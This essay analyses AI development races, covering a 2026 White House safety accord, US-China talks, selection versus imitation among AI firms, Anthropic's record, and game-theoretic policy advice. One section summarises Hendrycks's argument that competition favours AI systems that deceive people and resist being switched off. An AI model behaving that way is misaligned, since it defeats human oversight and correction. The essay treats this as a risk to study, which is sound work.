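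Competition law complicates any agreement. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Zuckerberg had cited liability and competition as reasons for staying out, and that plaintiffs were soon making the same argument in an antitrust suit against four of his rivals. Amodei had conceded that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. A court could see a deal to develop more slowly as similar to a cartel's deal to restrict output, whereas bargaining models usually assume that the players are free to strike a deal.

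### What the White House accord contains

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). Mascellino lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Five of the six companies train frontier models. No Chinese company took part.

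The text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it enters computer systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
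- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, creates no new regulatory duties and leaves open whether Congress or regulators should later write its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, credited the companies with accepting responsibility.

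Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a coordinated slowdown less than two weeks before they signed. They could sign without contradicting themselves because the accord sets no limit on the speed of development. When any party can walk away, an agreement often settles on what the most reluctant party will accept, as this one did. It kept a looser form of the outside scrutiny in Amodei's first step and left out the limits on progress in his second.

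Gan applies a model of three racing labs to the accord and concludes that the accord wouldn't slow them down, because each lab would still gain as much from moving faster. Audits could lower the danger by making labs put more effort into safety. If every lab raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety research from 5% to 25%, the risk of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would also raise the share that goes to capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving less for serving customers. These figures depend on an assumed scenario, but the conclusion that the accord wouldn't slow the labs doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

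Two months later, Amodei (2026) asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a general rule for pacing. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken what Amodei called first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily. Safety frameworks had earlier followed the same pattern, in which a company adopts a practice, looks for partners and then asks the state to impose it on companies that decline.

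Public endorsements are easy to make, and the companies were still competing hard when they made theirs. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, OpenAI launched a range of more autonomous products and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. The events of 2026 are good evidence that developers negotiate with and anticipate one another, but much weaker evidence that any of them has slowed down as a result.

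### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have no population of superpowers to learn from, since each can observe only the other. So far they have dealt with AI through talks. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the channel but also urged Washington to stay ahead by maintaining export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips.

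Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), writes that Trump announced they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account of the talks called for keeping AI under human control at all times. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

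An unwritten understanding is hard to enforce when each side describes it differently. The incident channel may matter more, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model restraint is easier to sustain when each rival quickly learns what the other is doing. The channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would do little to expose a secret acceleration, because each side chooses what to report.

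### Where copying fits better

Copying better describes developers behind the frontier. Shipan and Volden found that larger cities relied less on imitation and learned more from others' experience, and a similar division is plausible among AI companies. A company such as South Korea's Naver, which signed the Seoul commitments and has its own framework, is unlikely to build the first model that crosses a dangerous threshold. A framework places little burden on such a company, and customers and governments increasingly expect one. There are more of these companies than frontier developers, none has much effect on the others, and each can revise its policy many times. Evolutionary models assume these conditions, although the companies seem to copy whatever is customary among respected developers rather than whatever earns most.

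Research staff fit the population assumption even better. In July 2026 employees of several competing companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter also urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require, and by late September it had more than 1,300 signatures from computer scientists, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Each new signature probably made signing less risky for the next employee, and models of spreading behaviour capture this effect well. Amodei's call came about two months after the letter and used its phrase, so an idea that had spread among many researchers became something for a few executives to negotiate.

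When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He calls this a race to the top and adds that it works best for the company in the lead.

This account comes from an interested party and names neither the practices nor the companies. If it is accurate, the practice spreads because it benefits the developers that adopt it, but the rival doesn't need to compare its total earnings with Anthropic's. Anthropic arranges for the candidate to tell the rival what it lost by not having the practice, which is the information a developer would want when comparing its own options.

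## Does competition weed out cautious companies and states?

A practice can become more common without anyone adopting it. If careless developers win customers from careful ones, the industry becomes less careful even though no company has changed its policy. This selection doesn't require companies to copy each other or plan ahead. If it were strong enough among frontier AI developers, evolutionary models could correctly predict where those developers end up even if they misdescribe how the developers make decisions.

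### Survivors who never calculated

Economists first used the idea that competition weeds out firms to defend their assumptions. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models assume firms maximise profit with full knowledge of their technology and prices. Real managers know much less. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that this need not matter. He imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An observer who knew which road had petrol could have predicted this, even though none of the travellers knew.

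Alchian claimed only that surviving firms make a profit, which requires them to do better than their actual competitors but not to make the largest profit possible. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that competition removes firms that stray far from maximum profit, so economists can treat the rest as if they maximised it. If customers won't pay for precautions, Friedman's argument implies that careful AI developers would lose ground, even if every chief executive wanted to be careful.

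Luck also affects which competitors survive. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. A long run of success is therefore poor evidence of a good strategy unless one knows how many competitors started.

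### Variety, habit and turnover

Edith Penrose objected to evolutionary models of firms in 1952, arguing that firms have nothing like genes and can deliberately change their surroundings. She also argued that competition is fierce because people set out to make money, so a theory that leaves out their motives can't explain why badly run firms fail. Sidney Winter took selection more seriously in 1964, but showed that it works only under demanding conditions.

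Competition can favour a policy only if some firm has tried it. Five leading developers can try at most five policies at any time. If they all test their models in much the same way, differences in their growth provide little evidence of how testing affects growth.

For competition to weed out caution or favor it, firms must also keep their habits long enough for growth or failure to change how common those habits are. If a company is careful when it wins its customers but careless a year later, its growth doesn't make caution more common. Safety policies can change quickly. Anthropic published the third version of its policy less than two and a half years after the first.

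Finally, successful firms have to expand at the others' expense, which can take a long time. Suppose careful and careless companies each start with half the market, and only the careless ones grow. If their sales rise by 10% a year, they need about 23 years to reach 90% of the market. At 50% a year, they need between five and six. AI companies can grow much faster than that, so selection among them could be quick. But outside money weakens the link between profit and growth. Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of advertising revenue, and investors can fund a start-up through years of losses.

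### Few states die

Kenneth Waltz applied a similar argument to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No higher authority protects states from one another, so those that neglect their security suffer, and the others come to resemble the most successful. Waltz conceded that states disappear far less often than firms. Much of the resemblance must therefore come from imitation, as when other armies copied the Prussian general staff after Prussia defeated France in 1871.

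Alexander Wendt argued in 1999 that because modern states rarely die, imitation and learning explain more of their behaviour than natural selection does. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) shows that states used to be eliminated often, since about half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. But the states most at risk were those between two rivals, and their location contributed more to their elimination than their policies did. Conquest also became rare after 1945.

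Neither the United States nor China is likely to disappear because it slowed its AI programme. The country that slowed down could lose influence, but there is no population of superpowers through which its rival's habits could then spread. Governments change much faster than states, and voters might remove a leader for slowing AI down or for refusing to.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) makes a bolder claim in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that few people use.

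Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour AI systems that deceive people and are hard to switch off. For example, a system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it. He calls such systems selfish, meaning only that their behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whatever they intend. He says unprecedented coordination could prevent competition from favouring them.

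The population in this argument consists of AI systems. This partly answers Penrose and Winter, because there are many more models than companies and new generations arrive every few months. But the argument then shows less about companies. One of Hendrycks's examples is Internet Explorer, which lost its users to browsers such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. The example shows selection among browsers, but the company survived by imitating its rival.

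Hendrycks's historical evidence is ambiguous in the same way. He describes a steady loss of safety, from the 1997 chess program Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to language models whose abilities surprise their developers. Transparent systems became less common mainly because researchers switched to methods that worked better, which didn't require any developers to fail.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the argument to companies as well, arguing that the good intentions of their staff can't withstand competitive pressure. Its examples are OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and later took on investors, and Anthropic, which began with safety research and later sold products. Both companies changed course and survived, so these cases show competition pressuring companies to change rather than eliminating careful ones.

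### Separating selection from changes of policy

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in support of his argument, can keep these two processes apart. George Price published it in 1970, three years before he and Maynard Smith launched evolutionary game theory. In words, the change in an average equals the part that comes from some members growing more than others, plus the part that comes from members changing themselves. For firms in a market:

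Δz̄ = Σ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ) zᵢ + Σ s′ᵢ (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)

zᵢ is the percentage of its budget that firm i spends on safety, sᵢ is its market share, and z̄ is the average of zᵢ weighted by market share. A prime marks the value a year later. Biologists usually write the selection part as a covariance between a trait and the growth of those who have it, which gives the same number.

Take three invented firms:

| | Market share | Spending on safety | Share a year later | Spending a year later |
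|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 50% | 10% | 60% | 8% |
| Firm B | 30% | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Firm C | 20% | 30% | 15% | 30% |

Average spending falls from 17% to 13.05%, a drop of 3.95 percentage points. The two parts are:

Shifting market shares: (0.10 × 10) − (0.05 × 20) − (0.05 × 30) = −1.5

Changes of policy: (0.60 × −2) + (0.25 × −5) + (0.15 × 0) = −2.45

Selection therefore accounts for 38% of the decline, and the firms' own decisions for 62%. Someone who saw only the averages might have attributed the whole decline to selection.

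The equation is true by definition, so it can't identify causes. Firm A may have grown because it had better salespeople. Even if safety had no effect on growth, there would be a one in six chance that the least careful of three firms grew fastest and the most careful grew slowest.

Several motives could also explain the 2.45 points. Firm B may have copied Firm A, calculated that its precautions weren't worth the money, or feared losing more customers. In the last case, competition made it less careful without driving it out of business. And if Firm B's spending fell because its most safety-minded employees resigned, selection among people would look like a change of company policy.

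### Who has left the frontier?

Very few frontier developers have disappeared. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI led the American industry in early 2025, and all five were still training frontier models in late 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions that xAI now belongs to SpaceX, and a rich owner can shield a developer from losses. The best-known earlier departure was Inflection AI, which stopped competing at the frontier in 2024 after Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. Inflection had struggled to find a business model, and it doesn't seem to have dropped out because it was too cautious.

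New companies keep entering the field. Former OpenAI staff launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. That year Safe Superintelligence, also new, raised money at a reported valuation of $32 billion. It had no product and promised to insulate its work from short-term commercial pressure, so at least some investors will back a developer that isn't rushing to sell a product.

Because so few companies have exited, most visible changes in caution have come from decisions by the survivors. Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause in February 2026 and slowed its training in November. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to predict text before later stages of training. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Anthropic's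 chief science officer welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and publishes his company's figures, though he sees drawbacks in relying on this measure. If developers adopted such limits together, they could all become more careful without any losing market share.

### Is caution punished?

Anthropic is the obvious test case. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, and it was the first to publish a safety framework. If competition quickly eliminated such companies, Anthropic should have struggled.

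Instead, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew nearly twelvefold in ten months. It rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and reached $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). Shortly afterwards, investors put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's for the first time.

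In October, Anthropic published its filing to go public, and in November it sold shares at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned buyers in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress and hurt its revenue. The shares still opened 34% above the offer price.

A reputation for caution doesn't prevent a company from reaching the front. Whether caution itself hurts a company is less certain, because most of Anthropic's growth came before its most burdensome precautions. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late 2026 the company postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, held back general releases until its safeguards against misuse improved, and began moving more than 100 technical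 staff from core capability teams to safety and security. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on Anthropic's market share will take months to appear.

Anthropic's growth also fits Hendrycks's account, in which companies stay competitive by giving up restraint. Its revenue rose about fivefold between January and May 2026, and it loosened its safety policy in February. The policy changed too late in this period to explain much of the increase, but the change makes Anthropic a poor example of a company that grew while its caution stayed constant. Sceptics doubt that the caution was ever more than a sales pitch, and Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk the company's marketing department.

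Anthropic has suffered one clear penalty for restraint, but it came from the government rather than the market. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused to agree that the military could use its models for any lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

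In the filing, the company says the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. It also warns that its views on safety could provoke "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Even so, the fivefold rise in revenue came in the months around the ban. Refusing certain uses also differs from SAFE development in the race models, where caution puts developers at a disadvantage by slowing them down.

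### Is caution rewarded?

The opposite claim is that Anthropic succeeded because it was careful. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on careful companies attracting recruits, and he says they sometimes attract customers too. The investment site inter.capital says that Anthropic's safety research and its legal status as a public benefit corporation help it win business in regulated industries. It also cites surveys that give Claude between 42% and 54% of companies' AI coding work, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. But the site's profile of Anthropic is promotional, which makes it weak evidence, and the survey figures don't show why customers chose Claude.

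Axios credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. That focus may have been linked to caution, since businesses value reliability, but a careless company could also have chosen it. The lead could also be due to luck. If safety had no effect on growth, the most careful of five developers would still be ahead one time in five.

Caution may also be a result of success rather than its cause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. A company with that much money can afford a six-week delay more easily than one that needs its next model to raise funds.

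Growth then slowed in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue rose by 45% to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in those months and blames unpopular models, data retention problems and a strong new rival. Anyone who credits caution for the spring boom would also need to explain why it didn't prevent the summer slowdown.

The filing does show that Anthropic fears being left behind. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. A month later, it announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for that purpose, so it was willing to give up some speed despite the fear, but only a little. OpenAI publicly echoed the call for guardrails, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Lotz doesn't report whether OpenAI also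 used the six weeks to get ahead.

### People who leave

Employees can leave a company much more easily than companies can leave the industry. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, complained publicly that safety had come second to products, and soon joined Anthropic. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Trent, Coxon said that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

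The effect of such departures on caution depends on where people go. Suppose two companies have 1,000 employees each, with 200 working on safety at the first and 300 at the second. If 50 safety staff move from the first company to the second, the share of employees working on safety falls from 20% to 16% at the first and rises from 30% to 33% at the second, while the combined share stays at 25%. If the 50 leave frontier AI development altogether, the combined share falls to 23%.

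The industry's average level of caution can be misleading, because one careless developer can cause a disaster. If safety staff leave a less careful company for a more careful one, the industry employs as many of them as before, but the company they left has become more dangerous. A few famous resignations don't show how many staff are moving or whether the companies hired replacements.

### Evidence that could decide it

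To separate selection from policy changes, researchers would need yearly figures from every serious developer, including those that failed. The figures should cover the share of staff and computing power that goes to safety, the length of any delays, market share and new funding. Companies rarely publish most of this, though outside auditors could collect it in a standard format.

Five companies would still be a small sample. If safety had no effect on growth, the five would line up perfectly by chance, from least careful and fastest-growing to most careful and slowest-growing, one time in 120. If one pair of neighbours could be swapped, the chance would rise to one in 24. The study would therefore have to include smaller developers, even though they don't compete for the lead.

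Researchers could learn more from precautions that companies didn't choose. California's SB 53 requires a published safety framework only from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so researchers could compare companies just above that threshold with those just below it. A court order that delayed one company's model would also help, because the delay wouldn't depend on how well the company was already doing.

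Anthropic chose to delay, but the delay is still a useful test because the company announced it before anyone knew the result. If speed matters as much as it does in the race models, more customers should move to rivals during 2027 than the quality of existing AI models would lead us to expect. Researchers could ask those customers why they switched, investors why they turned Anthropic down, and employees why they left.

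## Which policy advice holds whichever model is used?

Studies of evolutionary race models usually end with advice for governments and companies. Most of that advice comes from simulations of 100 players who copy one another. The table lists seven common recommendations and how well each holds when there are only two to five developers and when they calculate or look ahead instead of copying.

| Recommendation | Many who copy | A few who copy | A few who calculate | A few who look ahead |
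|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the private cost of UNSAFE | Helps | Helps, but takes a larger penalty | Helps | Helps |
| Limit the number of racers | Helps | Helps slightly in one shared race, backfires in paired races | Helps | Helps |
| Regulate only inside the dilemma zone | Holds if only developers' payoffs count | Upper edge rises as far as 1.00 | Above 0.67, the problem becomes one of trust | No fixed zone, because expectations matter |
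| Build agreements in small groups | Helps | Fails if there is only one group | Helps if every member is essential | Helps if no leading rival stays out |
| Punish, reward or bind developers | Helps | Needs heavy outside penalties | Enforced pledges work | Threats must be credible |
| Make capabilities and safety practice visible | Lets SAFE spread, but UNSAFE too | Visible profits add pressure | Can raise or lower the danger | Fast detection usually helps |
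| Warn of a shared catastrophe | Helps only if some developers would escape it | No effect | Helps if a developer's own choice adds to the danger | Can stop a race |

### Raise the private cost of UNSAFE development

A private cost falls only on the developer who plays UNSAFE. It lowers that developer's earnings relative to its rival's, which matters to a developer that copies the higher earner, and relative to what it would have earned by playing SAFE, which matters to one that calculates its best move. The cost therefore discourages UNSAFE play in every model.

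The models differ on how large the penalty must be. The table gives the expected penalty per round above which SAFE has the advantage in the short race with a setback risk of 0.6. In this race, two SAFE developers earn 50 each per round, two UNSAFE developers earn 30 each, and a lone UNSAFE developer earns 60 while its rival earns nothing.

| Who is racing | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| Two who calculate and trust each other to be SAFE | 10 |
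| 100 who copy and race in pairs | 20 |
| Two who calculate and expect the worst of each other | 30 |
| Three who copy and race in pairs | 40 |
| Two who can copy only each other | 60 |

A regulator who assumed that two developers were calculating and trusting could set the penalty at a sixth of what two copiers would need.

Making SAFE cheaper should work the same way, and it is the first recommendation that LaCroix and Mohseni draw from their model. In the short race, however, the precautions themselves cost only 1 per round. SAFE is a disadvantage there mainly because it is slower, so paying for a developer's safety tests would change little unless it also saved time.

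In forward-looking models too, it matters how much of the expense and danger of racing each developer bears. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh, pacing became possible at a yearly risk of 5%, and constant racing stopped being an equilibrium above 10%. If a levy on faster development meant that a year of racing raised profits by 15% instead of 20%, those thresholds would fall to 2.5% and 7.5%. Gan calculates that if each of three labs had to count all the danger its own research creates, instead of a third of it, labs would cut the share of computing power they spend on making models more capable from 50% to about 3%, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%.

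The penalty has to come before the accident, because a developer that suffers a setback in the race model loses everything it won. It then can't pay a fine unless it has other assets.

People may also respond less than the models predict. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants who chose UNSAFE bore the setback risk themselves, but participants chose UNSAFE just as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. A certain and immediate fine might have had more effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

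### Limit the number of racers

Restraint is easier for developers who calculate their best strategy when they have fewer competitors. In the short race, mutual SAFE is an equilibrium when the setback risk exceeds 0.67 with two developers in the race, 0.78 with three and 0.87 with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) also conclude in *Racing to the Precipice* that extra teams can add to the danger. In Gan's model, two labs devote 11% of their computing power to capability research and face a 53% risk of catastrophe. With three labs the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four they are 95% and 81%.

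Gan's figures apply when the labs divide a fixed amount of danger between them. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, the labs may devote a smaller share of their computing power to capability research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

For a similar reason, limiting the number of developers helps those who look ahead to stay SAFE. Suppose the race repeats with each generation of models, the setback risk is 0.6, and one breach makes everybody play UNSAFE from the next race onwards. Two developers can sustain SAFE if each values the next race at least a third as much as the current one. Three must each value it at least two thirds as much, and five at least 83% as much, because a developer who cheats takes the whole prize instead of a fifth of it.

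Whether having fewer developers makes copiers safer depends on whom they race against. At a setback risk of 0.95, with β = 0.1 and rare mutations, five copiers who race in pairs are UNSAFE less than 1% of the time, but that rises to 68% if only two remain. If all five compete for the same prize, they are UNSAFE 83% of the time, and reducing them to two lowers this to 68%. Frontier AI looks more like one shared race, so having fewer developers would help a little even if they all copied.

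The case for fewer racers therefore rests mainly on models of calculating and forward-looking developers, although evolutionary papers make it too. None of these calculations include the drawback that a cap on the number of developers would directly protect the incumbents and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics expect government intervention to have this effect.

Fernández Domingos and Han more broadly recommend reducing competitive pressure and promoting cooperation, based on how participants reacted to their rivals' moves. But every participant faced one rival, the same prize and the same rules, so the experiment can't show how people would behave under less pressure.

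### Regulate only inside the dilemma zone

Han and colleagues would require SAFE only in the dilemma zone, where the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78 for a speed advantage of 1.5 and a population of 100. They argue that this requirement would have no effect at higher risks and would reduce the developers' payoffs at lower ones.

The upper edge is a poor guide to frontier AI because it rises to 1.00 as the population falls to two. A regulator who was sure that the risk was 0.85 would leave 100 copiers alone but would have to regulate three copiers. Little is lost by requiring SAFE where developers would have chosen it anyway, whereas if the regulator wrongly leaves them alone, each earns about 11 per round instead of 50. A regulator in doubt should therefore ignore the upper edge and keep the rules in place at high risks.

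The lower edge reflects only developers' payoffs, and it falls quickly once a setback also hurts the public. If each setback harmed the public by 50, the amount a SAFE developer earns, SAFE would be better for developers and the public combined above a risk of 0.20 instead of 0.33. If the harm were 500, that threshold would be 0.04. The low-risk region in Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same weakness. Both firms earn more there by racing, but only because the model counts no harm from a disaster except the firms' own lost profits.

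Regulators also have to know which zone they are in. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues later conceded, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), that this means knowing the risk and the speed advantage in advance, which is hard with a new technology.

A flat penalty could partly solve this problem. Suppose every UNSAFE developer in the short race pays 50 per round, which is what a SAFE developer loses when its rival turns UNSAFE. Two calculating developers would then both choose SAFE above a risk of 0.33 and both choose UNSAFE below it. A large population of copiers would do almost the same, but two developers who copied only each other would still be mostly UNSAFE up to a risk of 0.67. The regulator wouldn't need to know the risk, because developers who cut corners already bear it. It would still have to know the value of the prize and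 find out who was cutting corners, and it would need a higher penalty if the public was at risk.

### Build agreements in small groups

LaCroix and Mohseni recommend starting with small, decentralised groups, such as individual laboratories and professional bodies, and letting success spread from one group to the next. They also advise making participation voluntary and asking for a few things at a time, since people who would accept any one rule may refuse the whole package.

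The advice works only if there are other groups to learn from. With a cost of 0.1, LaCroix and Mohseni's selection strength of 5 and rare mutations, three copiers with nobody else to observe would defect 73% of the time, and five would defect 88% of the time. The smaller group does better, but it would still defect more often than it cooperates.

Calculating developers can do well in a single small group, but they may need an agreement that requires a larger share of them to take part. In the population model, by contrast, LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation is more likely when success requires a smaller share of the group. Suppose three calculating developers each have an endowment of 1, an expected loss of 0.5 if the agreement fails and a cost of 0.1 for taking part. If two participants are enough, the third gains by dropping out, because it keeps 1 instead of 0.9. If the agreement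 needs all three, a developer who drops out ends up with 0.5 instead of 0.9, so each has a reason to stay. A treaty that takes effect only after every party has ratified it works this way, but a single refusal can block it.

An agreement among a small group also has to include every serious competitor. In the race model, two signatories who keep their promise to play SAFE win nothing against an outsider who plays UNSAFE.

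### Punish, reward or bind developers

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) find that SAFE developers who slow down UNSAFE rivals reduce UNSAFE play in the dilemma zone, but can also suppress risk-taking that would benefit the developers as a group. Rewards that speed up SAFE rivals avoid this side effect, so Han and colleagues prefer them when the level of risk is unknown. In the 2021 study of voluntary commitments, developers can sign a pledge to be SAFE, and only those who break it can be punished. This reduces UNSAFE play in the dilemma zone without affecting low-risk races.

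A developer's threat to punish a rival is hard to believe if both calculate their payoffs. The strongest sanction in the 2020 study stops both developers, and the punisher keeps losing 1 per round to its own precautions. At a setback risk of 0.6, the punisher could turn UNSAFE instead and get a payoff of 30. A rival who can work this out won't take the threat seriously. The sanction works better on copiers, who don't consider whether a threat is credible. It shrinks the UNSAFE developer's payoff lead from 60 to 1, so two copiers who could only punish or be UNSAFE would be UNSAFE 52% of the time instead of 99.8%.

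Rewards between rivals are fragile under any rule, because a developer who helps a competitor slows itself down. Even in the simulations, rewarders stay rare, since other SAFE developers accept the help without returning it. A government could pay the reward itself, but a payment of 20 to every SAFE developer would change each comparison between SAFE and UNSAFE exactly as much as a penalty of 20 on every UNSAFE developer. It would therefore discourage low-risk innovation just as much, so the advantage the study finds for rewards wouldn't carry over to a general subsidy.

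Advice to use pledges holds best across the models, provided that an outside party enforces them. At a setback risk of 0.6, two calculating developers would both sign, because each earns 50 under the pledge and 30 without it. A penalty just above 10 would then stop either from cheating. Two copiers would need a penalty above 60, because a developer that cheats earns 60 more than its partner.

In the 2021 model, most developers who are willing to sign play UNSAFE against anyone who refuses. That does limited damage when developers meet in pairs, because the other pairs are unaffected. If five developers share one race, one refusal could send all of them back to racing. Meta's initial refusal to join a coordinated slowdown in September 2026 shows that this is a practical concern.

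### Make capabilities and safety practice visible

Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger can rise when developers know how strong their rivals are, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, knowing how fast a rival is progressing makes restraint easier.

An outside evaluator could report on a company's pace without revealing much about its strength, for example by confirming that the company's internal models are below an agreed limit without publishing how far below. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators for this purpose, because an evaluator who sees unreleased models shortens the time during which a firm can race unnoticed. But in their earlier model, modest improvements in monitoring can make firms wait for each other to stop.

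Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would add to a danger that all of them faced. In the model, labs slow down as much as they would under a common rule. Gan says real open-source releases fall short of this ideal because they arrive late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use the findings too.

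If developers copy each other, the effect of visible information depends on whether it is about safety practice or profit. SAFE can't spread if nobody can see how a careful developer works. But the laboratory markets grew more competitive when firms could see what each rival earned, and a developer who visibly profits from skipping precautions may attract imitators. Governments can do little about this, because revenue and investment are hard to hide.

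In the evolutionary model, too much monitoring can also lower developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues find that this happens when the prize is distant and the risk of a setback is fairly low, because fear of detection makes developers more cautious than is good for them as a group. As with the dilemma zone, this conclusion leaves out harm to the public.

### Warn developers of a shared catastrophe

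A calculating developer responds to a disaster it would help cause much as it would to a penalty. In the race with a setback risk of 0.6, a developer that trusts its rival to be SAFE will choose SAFE too if it believes that cutting corners would add 10 to its own expected losses. If it doesn't trust its rival, the added loss has to be 30. Two developers that copy each other ignore a warning of disaster however large the loss, because a shared loss cancels out when they compare payoffs.

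A warning can have a larger effect on firms that look ahead, depending on how alarming it is. In the Fudenberg and Koh example, a warning that raised both firms' estimate of the yearly risk from 3% to 7% would make pacing possible but not certain. One that raised it to 12% would make a leading firm slow down whatever its rival did.

LaCroix and Mohseni recommend estimating the risks accurately, but add that overstating them may do less harm than understating them. That is reasonable in their model, where fear only encourages cooperation, but riskier advice for a few rivals who distrust each other. In Tan's model of pre-emption, a player who thinks it is more careful than its rival deploys sooner the worse it expects a catastrophe to be. An exaggerated warning could therefore speed up a race, and developers who discovered the exaggeration might ignore the next warning.

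Warnings work best, then, when they reach all the developers together and concern a danger that restraint would actually reduce.

### What the modellers claim

The modellers are mostly cautious about their results. Han and colleagues describe their race model as a tool to help policymakers think. They point out that unsafe behaviour might lengthen a race, for example by damaging public trust, and that general AI may require solutions to many smaller problems, each with its own race. LaCroix and Mohseni call their results "tentative hypotheses" that need evidence and experiments. Gan writes that the calculations describe a scenario, and that labs might behave differently if they could change course during the race.

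Simple models aren't meant as forecasts, and they can be useful even if no company behaves exactly like their players. For example, a model can correct the mistaken intuition that reciprocity will restrain developers in a short race because it works in many other repeated games. That correction doesn't depend on knowing the real setback risk.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) offers the related defence that readers of its payoff tables should focus on the order of the outcomes and give the numbers little weight. The order is enough to determine what calculating players do in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, but copying models also depend on the numbers. In the Stag Hunt, hunters prefer a shared stag to a hare whether the stag is worth 3 or 5 to each of them, yet imitation favours hare at 3 and stag at 5. The edges of the dilemma zone also depend on the numbers.

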